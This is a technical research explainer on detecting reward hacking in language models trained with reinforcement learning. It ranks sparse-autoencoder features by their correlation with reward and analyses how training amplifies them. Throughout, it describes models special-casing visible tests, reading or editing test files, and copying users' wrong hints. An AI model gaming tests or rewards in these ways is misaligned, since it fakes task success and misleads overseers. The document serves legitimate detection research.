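# Finding goal-tracking and shortcut-tracking features from reward correlations, without labelled examples of reward hacking

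## Proxy rewards, internal features and what counts as a label

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The designers choose a score that is easy to measure and that they hope correlates with what they want, but the two almost never match exactly. A model can therefore raise its score by getting better at the task or by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

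Most work on reward hacking examines what a model writes. A smaller body of work records the model's internal activity during each attempt, breaks that activity into thousands of components, and searches for the ones that rise and fall with the score. The main advantage of this search is that it needs no examples of cheating. However, because honest skill and cheating both raise the score, the search can find components of either.

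### A coding task with a loophole

Suppose a model must write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The prompt shows three tests; in one of them, the list 4, 9, 7 must give 7. The model receives a reward of 1 if its code passes all three tests and 0 otherwise. It can solve the problem by writing code that sorts any list from largest to smallest and returns the second entry. It can also special-case the tests by writing three `if` statements that recognise the test lists and return the expected answers. Both programs receive a reward of 1, but the special-cased one doesn't work on other lists.

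The task reward is the score the designers would give if they could measure success on the intended task, which in this example means writing code that works on every list. It is usually unavailable during training. The proxy reward is the score used in training, which here is whether the code passes the visible tests. A gold score is a more trustworthy measure that experiments use in place of the task reward, typically based on hidden tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, gets its gold score by holding out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. In a few artificial settings, the gold score is exact. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding environment based on an arithmetic game in which the player must reach a target using each given number once. Its gold score checks the model's expression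 against the original numbers, which settles whether the model solved the puzzle. Training does not use this check.

Reward hacking means earning high proxy reward while failing the intended task. In practice, researchers apply the term to a single rollout, which is one complete attempt by the model at one prompt. Khalifa and colleagues call a rollout a hack when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, give partial credit for each test passed and count a solution as a hack when it scores at least 0.8 on an incomplete proxy test suite and below 0.1 on the complete one. They label solutions that pass the proxy suite but score between 0.1 and 0.8 on the complete suite "narrow-honest". This class is useful because an honest function that mishandles negative numbers may also pass three visible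 tests and fail some hidden ones. A pass/fail true reward would give that function the same label as one that hard-codes the three visible answers in `if` statements.

Reward hacking can also be defined for a whole policy, meaning the model considered as a way of choosing outputs. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy. They call it hacking when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. A model that special-cases one problem in twenty and solves the rest better than before would not count as hacking under this definition. The rollout is the more useful unit for a search among internal features, since each feature has a value for each rollout.

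### From rewards to an update

Many of the relevant training runs use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model produces a group of rollouts, and a checker gives each one a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the second-largest-number problem. Five pass the visible tests, so the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48.

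| Rollouts | Visible tests (proxy reward) | Hidden tests (gold score) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 that solve the problem | 1 | 1 | +0.77 |
| 2 that special-case the tests | 1 | 0 | +0.77 |
| 3 that fail | 0 | 0 | −1.29 |

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the rollout's advantage. The algorithm changes the model's parameters to make tokens more probable if their advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Limits on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the changes moderate.

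If one leaves those safeguards aside, pass/fail rewards allow a compact description of the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when k of G rollouts pass, the update for that prompt is

update = σ × (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) ÷ G

Here s₊ is the parameter change that would make a passing rollout more likely, averaged over all passing rollouts, and s₋ is the same average for failing rollouts. The multiplier σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when all rollouts pass or all fail, so a unanimous group produces no update. In the example, σ is 0.48 and s₊ averages over all five passing programs, including the two special-cased ones, because GRPO uses only the checker's verdicts and has no information about how a program passed.

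### Features, dictionaries and one number per rollout

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A feature is a direction or unit in these activations whose strength an analyst can measure. Ideally, one feature would be strong when the model is writing a general algorithm, and another would be strong when it is copying an expected answer from a test.

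If the analyst already knows which property to look for, a probe will often do: a small classifier that reads a property from the activations, after training on examples with and without it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such examples. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual form. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer vector of feature strengths,

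z = ReLU(W x + b)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt vector and also the total strength of the features in use. The penalty on strength pushes most entries of z to zero for any given token, and the entries that remain often correspond to something a person can recognise. The dictionaries are large. The main one that Yan and colleagues use has about 262,000 features, all of them nameless until somebody inspects the texts on which they are strong.

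The loss used to train the SAE does not include reward, even in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), which uses reward to choose the training texts.

Which model the SAE is applied to also matters. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply an SAE to the model they are training. Yan and colleagues feed one model's finished transcripts to a second model and take features from the second model. Those features can describe what the first model wrote, but they are not direct evidence of what happened inside it.

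An SAE gives a strength for every feature at every token, but the reward is a single number for the whole rollout, so the analyst has to pool each feature's token values. The maximum keeps only the highest value, which suits code that special-cases a test in one line of a long program. The mean dilutes that line across the rest of the output. The sum grows with the length of the rollout, so a sum-pooled feature can measure verbosity instead. A fourth option records only whether the feature was present. Soubki and colleagues use the maximum, while Yan and colleagues compute all four and keep the candidates from each.

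The reward correlation is the correlation, across rollouts, between a feature's pooled strength and the reward received. It runs from −1 to +1 and helps predict which features training will amplify. With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with reward by chance, so Soubki and colleagues rank features on one set of rollouts and confirm the ranking on another. They also drop any feature that is active on fewer than 10% of samples. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the same filter could remove a feature that tracks a hack appearing in only 2% of rollouts early in training.

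A feature that is strong on easy problems will correlate with raw reward across prompts, even if it is equally strong in every rollout for a given problem and so cannot distinguish passing attempts from failing ones. Correlating features with the advantage largely removes this effect, because the advantage compares each rollout only with others from the same prompt.

### Why work without labelled hacks

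The direct way to find a feature for cheating is to train a probe to distinguish rollouts that cheat from rollouts that do not. The labels usually come from a gold score, or from a judge model with written instructions. The judge in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reads the prompt and the final answer, and for coding tasks its instructions cover hardcoding the tests or any other way of passing them without solving the task. Khalifa and colleagues use a monitor with narrower instructions when they test their models on ordinary programming problems. It flags code that copies values from the visible tests or returns a fixed answer. A program that reads the answers from the test file fits neither description, but *EvilGenie* lists this as one of the ways an agent can hack, along with editing the test files.

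Labels of this kind cover only hacks that somebody has already thought of or caught, but GRPO reinforces any behaviour that earns reward. If the designers close one loophole halfway through a run, other exploits that still earn reward continue to become more common. Beigi and colleagues observed this shift after blocking exploits in their own environment. Early in a run, there may also be no hacks to label.

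A label-free method, which uses no examples marked as hacking, doesn't depend on such a list, but its results are ambiguous because a feature's high correlation with reward doesn't show what the feature represents. With a probe trained on hacks, we at least know what it is supposed to detect.

### Four grades of supervision

A "label-free" method uses no labelled examples of reward hacking, but it can still rely on other knowledge about the task. Sorting methods by what the analyst supplies besides the rollouts and their activations shows how they differ.

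| Grade | What the analyst supplies | In the coding example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proxy reward only | Pass or fail on the visible tests |
| 2 | Proxy reward, plus a human or model reading of the features found | Somebody inspects the top features and notices that one is strong on copied test answers |
| 3 | A concept named in advance, with example sentences | Sentences about matching the tests instead of solving the problem |
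| 4 | A gold score or labelled hacks | Hidden tests, or programs marked as special-cased |

The feature ranking in Soubki and colleagues is grade 1 because it needs the reward but no description of any feature. The division of texts into "good" and "bad" reasoning in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* is also grade 1. The two groups are defined by cut-offs on the reward (at least 2.0 for good, at most 0.5 for bad, on a scale from −1 to 3), so they contain no independent judgement of the reasoning, even though they look like labels. Yan and colleagues work at grade 2, because a language model describes what each candidate feature responds to and rates how interesting it is, and developers of the training environment assess a selection of the resulting hypotheses. Grade 2 adds more outside information than it appears to, because a reader who recognises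 a feature as cheating is using their own idea of what cheating is.

Some methods fall between grades. The method of Beigi and colleagues resembles grade 3 because they name their concepts in advance, including reasoning about exploits. For each concept, they compute a direction by subtracting the average activations of low-scoring examples from those of high-scoring ones. Judge models assign the scores, and the underlying set of solutions includes hacks identified with the gold test suite, so the method also uses grade 4 information.

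A gold score shares a grade with labelled hacks because anyone with both the proxy reward and a gold score can produce labels by comparing them. A method that uses only the gold score is literally label-free, but it has much the same information as one that uses labels. The grade describes how a method finds its features, so if a study finds them at grade 1 and then checks them at grade 4, the search is still grade 1.

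### What a reward-correlated feature may be

A feature that correlates with reward can be one of three kinds. A goal-tracking feature is strong when the model succeeds at the intended task, which in the example is writing code that finds the second-largest number of any list. A shortcut-tracking feature is strong when the model earns proxy reward by an unintended route, such as copying test answers. The reward does not target a hitchhiker feature, but training amplifies or suppresses it because it occurs together with rewarded behaviour. If the model tends to write tidy comments in programs that pass, training will make tidy comments more common, although the tests don't check for them. The term comes from Soubki and colleagues, who distinguish hitchhiking from reward hacking and note that hitchhiking can occur even when the reward measures the task correctly.

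Related work often sorts features into only two categories. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), which concerns reward models learned from human preferences, separates causal factors from spurious ones such as response length and style. A third category helps because length can correlate with reward for different reasons. Length is a shortcut if the reward model scores answers higher for being longer, but a hitchhiker if the reward depends only on correctness and correct answers happen to be longer. The same feature can therefore change category when the reward changes, even if the model stays the same.

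In the group of eight rollouts above, a feature present only in the three honest solutions has a reward correlation of 0.60. A feature present only in the two special-cased programs has a correlation of 0.45, and a feature for tidy comments, present in four of the passing programs and one of the failing ones, has a correlation of 0.47. If the model had special-cased three times and solved the problem twice, the honest and special-casing features would have swapped values, because the proxy reward alone does not distinguish the three kinds of feature.

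## Why training amplifies features that go with reward

A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, and reinforcement learning changes how often it gives each answer. If a feature is strong in the answers that become more common, its average strength rises, even if the reward does not depend on the feature. Soubki and colleagues describe this process with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a biological trait changes from one generation to the next.

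### The Price equation for one update

Take one feature and one training update, and define the following for each pair of a prompt and a rollout:

- p and p′ are the probabilities of the pair before and after the update.
- w = p′ ÷ p is the reweighting. A rollout that becomes 40% more likely has w = 1.4.
- f and f′ are the feature's pooled strengths when the same text runs through the model before and after the update.
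- F and F′ are the averages of the feature over everything the model writes, before and after.

The derivation only rearranges the definition of an average. With E for an average taken under the old probabilities p, and p′ = w × p,

F′ − F = E[w f′] − E[f]

= E[w f] − E[f] + E[w (f′ − f)]

The new probabilities must sum to 1, so w averages 1. This means that E[w f] − E[f] equals E[w f] − E[w] E[f], which is the definition of a covariance. Therefore

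**F′ − F = Cov(w, f) + E[w (f′ − f)]**

The first term, selection, raises the feature's average if the feature was strong in the rollouts that gained probability. The second term, transmission, is the change in the feature's activation on the same text, which occurs because an update can alter the layers that compute the activations. A property of the text itself, such as whether a program contains an `if` statement, has no transmission term.

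Suppose the model has four possible rollouts for the second-largest-number problem, all equally likely at first, and the feature responds to tidy comments.

| Rollout | p | p′ | w | f | f′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 3 | 2 |
| Special-cases the tests | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Fails, with comments | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Fails, without comments | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

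The feature's average starts at 1.5 and the average of w × f is 1.7, so selection contributes +0.20. The reading on the first rollout drops from 3 to 2, so transmission contributes 1.4 × (−1) ÷ 4 = −0.35. The total change is −0.15, which matches the drop to the new average of 1.35. The measured feature went down here even though training made commented programs more common.

### From reweighting to reward

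The reward does not appear in the Price equation, which holds for any update. To bring it in, we need a model of how training chooses w. A common one treats training as maximising the average reward minus a penalty, (1/λ) × KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new distribution of rollouts has moved from the original. A short proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) establishes that exactly one distribution achieves this maximum. For a prompt x and a rollout y, it is

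p_λ(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(λ r(x, y)) ÷ Z

Here p₀ is the original model, r is the reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to 1. A larger λ means stronger optimisation. Since Z also depends on λ, differentiating the feature's average with the quotient rule gives

dF/dλ = E[f r] − E[f] E[r] = Cov(f, r)

with all averages taken over rollouts for one prompt. At λ = 0, this is the covariance among the untrained model's own rollouts, which an analyst can estimate before training starts.

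*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves an exact version for any λ. The change in the average of f is Cov(f, exp(λr)) ÷ Z. Since exp(λr) ÷ Z is the reweighting w for this policy, the theorem is the selection term of the Price equation with w written in terms of the reward. For small λ, the change is approximately λ × Cov(f, r). In the four-rollout example, a reward of 1 for passing and a λ of about 0.85 produce the probabilities in the table. Cov(f, r) is 0.25, so the small-λ formula gives a rise of 0.21, close to the exact 0.20.

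Shapira and colleagues point out that strong optimisation can spread a behaviour even if its average reward is lower, because a few rollouts with extremely high rewards can dominate the average of exp(λr). This can't happen within a single prompt when rewards are pass/fail, because exp(λr) then takes only two values and its covariance with a feature has the same sign as the reward's.

GRPO uses advantages instead of raw rewards, but subtracting a group average leaves a covariance unchanged, so *No Free Lunch* (2025) treats the advantage as the reward up to a constant shift. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the effect of training for single tokens. When a policy shifts probability towards tokens with a high advantage, the expected value of the continuation initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between that value and the advantage. The same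 algebra applies when a feature replaces the continuation's value.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation σ, which changes how much each prompt counts. For pass/fail rewards,

Cov(f, advantage) = σ × (f₊ − f₋)

where f₊ and f₋ are the feature's averages in passing and failing rollouts. This has the same form as Bay and Yearick's formula for the whole update, with feature averages in place of parameter changes. The weighting is also the same: for a given gap between f₊ and f₋, evenly split prompts count most and unanimous ones count for nothing, as a proof in *BV-Blend* (2026) confirms.

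### Within prompts and across prompts

The designers choose the prompts, so an update can only move probability between rollouts to the same prompt. The reweighting w therefore averages 1 within every prompt, and an analyst who pools rollouts from many prompts still gets the right value for Cov(w, f). Rewards don't have this property because some prompts are easier than others. When an analyst pools them, the covariance splits into two parts:

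pooled Cov(f, r) = average of the within-prompt covariances + covariance of the prompts' average f with their average r

Only the first part relates to what training does. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the average within-prompt covariance is positive, a small enough amount of optimisation raises the feature's average. The second part measures whether the feature is stronger on easy prompts.

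For example, suppose the model passes an easy prompt in seven of eight attempts and a hard one in one of eight. A feature that responds to the easy prompt's topic is present in all eight attempts at that prompt and in none at the other. Its correlation with reward, pooled over both prompts, is 0.75, which would put it near the top of most rankings. Within each prompt its correlation is zero, and reweighting that prompt's attempts cannot change the feature's average.

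*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows that the second part can account for nearly all of an apparently strong result. Bulut used 128 mathematics problems with 256 attempts each by a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and trained a probe to predict success from the model's activations four tokens into an attempt. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a successful attempt gets a higher score than a failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when he compared attempts across problems, but 0.496 when he compared attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough of both outcomes. On a public collection of 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, he predicted each outcome from the pass rate of the other attempts at that problem and got an AUROC of 0.873, without using the question or the attempt itself.

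Learned rewards have the same problem. In *Poolwise* (2026), a simple model that saw only the prompt predicted between 7% and 31% of the variation in a prompt's average score, depending on which of six reward models gave the scores. A feature that responds only to a conversation's topic could therefore correlate with reward.

Besides using the advantage, an analyst can subtract each prompt's average from both the feature and the reward before correlating them. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) describes a similar procedure for probes. The procedure centres the activations within each problem and counts how often a passing attempt outscores a failing one at the same problem.

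Centring removes the prompt's difficulty, but rollouts to the same prompt can still differ in several ways. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one in 71% of 237 pairs of answers to the same question. But in 78% of the pairs the correct answer stated its conclusion later, and a reader using only word frequencies in the same stretch of text reached 76%. The probe may have detected timing instead of correctness. This makes the probe hard to interpret, but we can still predict the direction of training. If correct answers tend to conclude later, rewarding correctness will also favour late conclusions, and a feature that tracks timing will rise.

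### Hitchhikers

A feature for late conclusions would be a hitchhiker feature. Soubki and colleagues define hitchhikers by averaging the selection term over all updates in a run, leaving out transmission. A trait that the reward does not explicitly target is a positive hitchhiker if this average is above zero and a negative one if it is below. In the four-rollout example, tidy comments are a positive hitchhiker because selection contributed +0.20, even though their measured average fell.

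We can compute the covariance in this definition from the rollouts, but we have to know how the reward works to tell that it does not target the trait.

The first of their three experiments isolates the effect without a language model. The policy is a table that gives a probability to each of 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Each of the 8,192 prompt-action pairs has a hidden quality drawn at random, and higher quality makes a reward of 1 more likely. Each pair also either has or lacks a trait. Soubki and colleagues made the trait more common among high-quality actions in some versions, less common in others and independent of quality in the rest. The reward depends only on quality, so the trait can't cause the reward.

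They trained the table with 2,000 GRPO updates. The trait became more common in versions where it correlated positively with quality and less common where it correlated negatively, although the reward was the same in all versions. The sum of the selection terms matched the trait's path exactly, as it must when one can list every action and the trait never changes. They also estimated selection from samples, because nobody can list everything a language model might write. With at least 64 samples per update, the estimate ended within 0.0052 of the true change.

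### Following a user's hints

In the second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. In five conditions, each prompt included a user's guess at the answer, which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. A sixth condition had no guesses. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, regardless of the user's guess. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question.

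The test of how much a model followed the user asked 512 fixed questions twice, with a different wrong guess from the user each time. The score is the share of responses that chose the first wrong option when the user suggested it, minus the share that chose that same option when the user suggested the other one. A model that ignores the user scores 0, and one that always copies the user's guess scores 1. The subtraction controls for wrong answers that the model would have picked anyway.

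Models trained with user guesses that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong guess in the test. In the other three conditions, the score ended close to zero. This is probably because a model that picks at random among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying a user who is right half the time doubles its reward. Copying a user who is right 25% of the time is no better than picking at random, and copying one who is right 10% of the time is worse.

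Soubki and colleagues estimated the selection term at each update by sampling responses from the old model and computing how likely the new model was to give the same responses. The sum of these estimates ended within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, averaged over the three runs.

They treat following the user as a hitchhiker because the reward depends only on correctness. The case is borderline. No rollout was rewarded for a wrong answer, so none met the definition of a hack. But if the designers wanted a model that does the arithmetic, copying the user's answer is an unintended route to the reward, and a feature for copying would be shortcut-tracking.

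### Fifteen features over twenty updates

The third experiment is the most relevant to a search among internal features. The model was Qwen3.5-2B-Base, and the SAE read its activations at layer 12 of 24. The task was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a reward of 1 for the correct final number. Before training, Soubki and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 300 questions, ranked the SAE features by reward correlation on half of the questions and checked the ranking on the other half. They kept 15 features:

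| Group | Initial reward correlation (first half) |
|---|---|
| 5 most positive | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| 5 most negative | −0.40 to −0.37 |
| 5 controls | −0.01 to 0.02 |

They then ran GRPO three times, for 20 updates each. To keep the experiment simple, they trained only the layers above layer 12. A given text therefore always produced the same activations at layer 12, which made f′ equal to f and the transmission term zero.

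The features with positive initial correlations generally rose and those with negative ones generally fell, while the controls stayed near their starting levels overall. Most of the movement was over by updates 3 to 5, though the model was still learning. The share of training rollouts with a correct answer rose from 16% in the first three batches to 63% in the last three. Soubki and colleagues do not explain why the features levelled off. Training may have quickly removed the rollouts that the features distinguished. Once a feature has about the same strength in every rollout, its covariance with anything is close to zero.

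For each update, they compared the estimated selection term with the change measured directly from separate rollouts. Across the ten reward-correlated features, the two had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. These figures leave out the five controls. Without the first three updates, where the largest changes might dominate, the correlation is 0.97 and the slope is 1.11.

Designers would not normally freeze half of a model during training, so Soubki and colleagues repeated the experiment with all layers trainable. The average size of transmission was now 55.2% of the observed change for the five positive features but only 2.1% for the five negative ones. For feature 27505, which had one of the highest initial reward correlations, selection over the first three updates contributed about +0.10 and transmission about −0.15. The feature's average fell in all three runs, even though its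 reward correlation correctly predicted that selection would push it up.

Another weakness of the initial correlations is that Soubki and colleagues pooled them over questions. Some of the ten features may rank highly partly because they are strong on easy questions. Pooling could also hide a real effect in a control, if a negative correlation within questions cancelled a positive one across them. This might have happened with feature 14034, whose initial correlation was close to zero. In every run with all layers trainable, selection lowered its average by 0.05 to 0.06 over the first three updates, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. Computing the correlations within each question would help settle this.

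The experiment also contained no reward hacking, because models earned reward only for correct answers. Soubki and colleagues did not try to interpret the 15 features, since their test did not require it. The results support the claim that selection moves reward-correlated features, but they do not show whether a feature for exploiting a flawed reward would rank among the top five.

### Accounting and forecasting

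Computing w requires the model's probabilities after the update, so the correlation of 0.98 is between two calculations, the estimate and the measurement, of a change that has already happened. It doesn't show that the estimate can predict the change in advance. With exact averages, the correlation would be 1 for any feature, reward and training algorithm. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, calls forms of the equation "simply notational descriptions for change", and Soubki and colleagues likewise present theirs as accounting.

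The 0.98 does test whether 512 rollouts are enough to estimate the selection term in practice. They were enough for single updates. In the runs with all layers trainable, Soubki and colleagues compared models three updates apart, and over the first such gap a few rollouts had such large weights that the 512 were only as informative as 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. They therefore rechecked the components for that gap with fresh rollouts from both models. This confirmed the opposing signs for feature 27505, but showed that some of the original estimates for other features were noticeably off.

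A forecast would use the correlations before training to predict how each feature changes. The third experiment provides some evidence that the direction of change is often predictable, but much less evidence that the size is. In the first run with all layers trainable, selection measured on fresh rollouts over the first three updates was 0.43 for feature 30882 and 0.11 for feature 25273, although both had initial correlations of about 0.26. Part of the difference arises because the change depends on the covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the feature and the reward, so of two features with the same correlation, the one that varies more will move further.

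Shapira and colleagues tested forecasting more directly, using sycophancy. They took questions in which a user states a false belief, generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then used another model to generate N answers per question and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others. The reward gap therefore predicted the direction of the change, even though it came from a different model's answers. However, picking the best of N answers leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the experiment tests selection by reward without the complications of a training algorithm.

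Those complications can be severe. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested a related formula during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The formula uses the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage to predict the change in entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Across five training set-ups, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes was generally small, perhaps partly because both fluctuated a lot from one update to the next. Jin and colleagues suspect the optimiser, because the formula assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the runs used AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter according to its past gradients. The choice of optimiser doesn't affect the Price equation, which uses the reweighting that actually occurred.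 A forecast from reward correlations has to assume that the reweighting will follow the reward, and in these runs the corresponding assumption about advantages held only weakly.

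## What a correlation with one reward cannot distinguish

Even a perfect forecast of which features training will amplify would not identify which of them track the task. Suppose an analyst has two ideal features for the model that must find the second-largest number in a list. One is present in every honest solution and nowhere else, and the other in every special-cased program and nowhere else. Real features are much noisier, so this is about as easy as a search can get.

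### The same search at two points in a run

Suppose the analyst records 1,000 rollouts early in training and another 1,000 later. Honest solutions and hacks both pass the visible tests.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | 300 | 100 |
| Hacks | 100 | 800 |
| Failures | 600 | 100 |
| Reward correlation of the honest-solution feature | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Reward correlation of the hack feature | 0.41 | 0.67 |

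If a feature occurs in a share a of the rollouts, all of which pass, and a share p of all rollouts pass, then

correlation = √( a(1 − p) ÷ (p(1 − a)) )

For a given pass rate, the correlation depends only on a, so the ranking orders these features by how common each route to the reward is. An analyst who takes the top feature gets the honest-solution feature early in the run and the hack feature later. Replacing rewards with advantages doesn't help, because an honest solution and a hack for the same prompt have the same advantage.

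An SAE supplies features without names, so we label them A and B. The early data consist of 300 passing rollouts with A, 100 passing rollouts with B, and 600 failing rollouts with neither. These counts could come from either a model that solved the problem 300 times and hacked it 100 times or one that hacked it 300 times and solved it 100 times. Any procedure that uses only the counts, whether a correlation, a regression or a neural network, gives the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in one of them. Collecting more rollouts would make the estimated proportions more precise, but would not show which feature tracks hacking.

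The later data are also ambiguous. The number of rollouts with feature A falls from 300 to 100, while the number with B rises from 100 to 800. Either the model has started hacking, or it has stopped using an early hack and learned the task. An analyst may find the first explanation more likely, but that judgement comes from experience with other training runs.

Hidden tests can distinguish whether A is the honest feature or the hack feature, because only honest solutions pass them. In the early data, A's correlation with the gold score would be 1.00 if A were the honest feature and −0.22 if it were the hack feature.

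### What ZIN proves

The same argument appears in general form in a theorem about supervised learning. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) considers data pooled from several environments, such as photographs from different places, with no record of which environment each example came from. The goal is to predict a label from its direct causes, called invariant features because their relation to the label is the same in every environment. Spurious features also correlate with the label, but the strength of the correlation varies between environments.

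Their example has two yes/no features and equal amounts of data from two environments. In the pooled data, X₁ matches the label 75% of the time and X₂ matches it 85% of the time. Two different processes produce exactly these data:

- X₁ causes the label, which copies it 75% of the time. X₂ then copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- X₂ causes the label, which copies it 85% of the time. X₁ then copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

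Every combination of X₁, X₂ and the label is equally frequent under both processes, so the pool cannot show which feature is invariant.

The theorem extends this to any joint distribution of features and label of this kind, with a mild condition on the spurious features. There is always another process that generates the same distribution but has a different set of invariant features, including at least one that was spurious before. The proof uses the fact that a joint distribution can be factored in any order. For one invariant feature Xᵥ, spurious features Xₛ and label Y,

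P(Xᵥ, Xₛ, Y) = P(Xₛ) × P(Y | Xₛ) × P(Xᵥ | Y, Xₛ)

The right-hand side, read from left to right, describes a way to generate the data. The spurious features are drawn first, the label is generated from them, and the old invariant feature is then generated from the spurious features and the label. This process reproduces the data exactly, with the formerly spurious features as the cause of the label. If there are several invariant features, the proof replaces one of them.

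The theorem allows a learner to succeed if it has a built-in preference that happens to suit the data. Lin and colleagues tested this with coloured handwritten digits. In one dataset the digit's shape was invariant and its colour spurious, and in the other the roles were reversed. EIIL, which infers the environments from the data, reached 67% test accuracy on the first dataset and 18% on the second. A method that received the true environments reached 66% and 85%.

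Reward hacking differs from the setting in ZIN, where the spurious features do not cause the label and comparing environments can expose them. Special-casing causes code to pass the visible tests on every problem that shows its tests. A method that perfectly identified the stable causes of the proxy reward would therefore keep both the goal-tracking feature and the shortcut-tracking feature. Comparing environments helps only if the shortcut stops increasing the reward in some of them.

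Lin and colleagues also prove when an additional variable Z, such as the place where someone took a photograph, is enough for their own method. It must meet two conditions:

1. For anyone who already knows the invariant features, grouping the examples by Z gives no further information about the label.
2. For every spurious feature, some grouping by Z changes how well that feature predicts the label.

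When both conditions and some technical assumptions hold, the method selects exactly the invariant features. It can select the wrong ones if either condition fails. A grouping that encodes the label breaks the first condition, as does one that gives each example its own weight based on its features and label. Splitting rollouts into passes and failures would therefore not create usable environments. The information that serves as Z has to come from another source, such as human annotations or time, which some methods for finding shortcuts use.

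One test was to predict smiling in photographs of celebrities, where smiling was correlated with gender in the training data. The method received other annotations, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", but not gender. Its accuracy in the worst test case was 48% with one annotation and 67% with seven. A method that received groups based on gender reached 75%.

### Why early agreement can mislead

Laidlaw and colleagues define hacking as occurring when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy breaks this correlation and pushes the true reward below the base policy's level. A proxy that leads to hacking therefore looks reasonable before it is optimised.

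The worked example fits this definition. The honest feature coincides with the gold score, so 0.80 is also the early correlation between the proxy reward and the gold score. That correlation later drops to 0.11, while the average gold score falls from 0.30 to 0.10.

Laidlaw and colleagues give a more realistic example from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. When the researchers optimised for speed, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward was about 25 times worse than under the base policy. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so data from normal driving would have contained almost no cases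 in which the two rewards diverged.

A feature search before training has the same limitation. If only one of the 400 passing rollouts in the early data were a hack, the hack feature's correlation with reward would be 0.04, close to the 0.03 or so that an unrelated feature typically reaches by chance with 1,000 rollouts. If there were no hacks, the feature would be constant and have no correlation. Soubki and colleagues note that a feature's correlation with reward may change during the run.

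Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how far the early correlation can be trusted. Measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

where r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy and χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. Suppose training makes every passing rollout 1.5 times as likely, giving 450 honest solutions, 150 hacks and 400 failures. With r = 0.80, the bound guarantees that the average gold score rises by at least 0.09, and it actually rises by 0.15. For the later data in the table, χ² is 5.45 and the bound allows a fall of up to 0.21. The actual fall is 0.20, so the guarantee is nearly as strong as it could be in this case. It just isn't worth much after such a large change.

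The reward alone does not explain that change. If training only reweighted rollouts by reward, the ratio of honest solutions to hacks for the same prompt would stay at three to one. Something else has to favour the hacks. For instance, special-casing may be easier to learn, or the model may first use it on problems it can't solve and then carry it over to problems it can.

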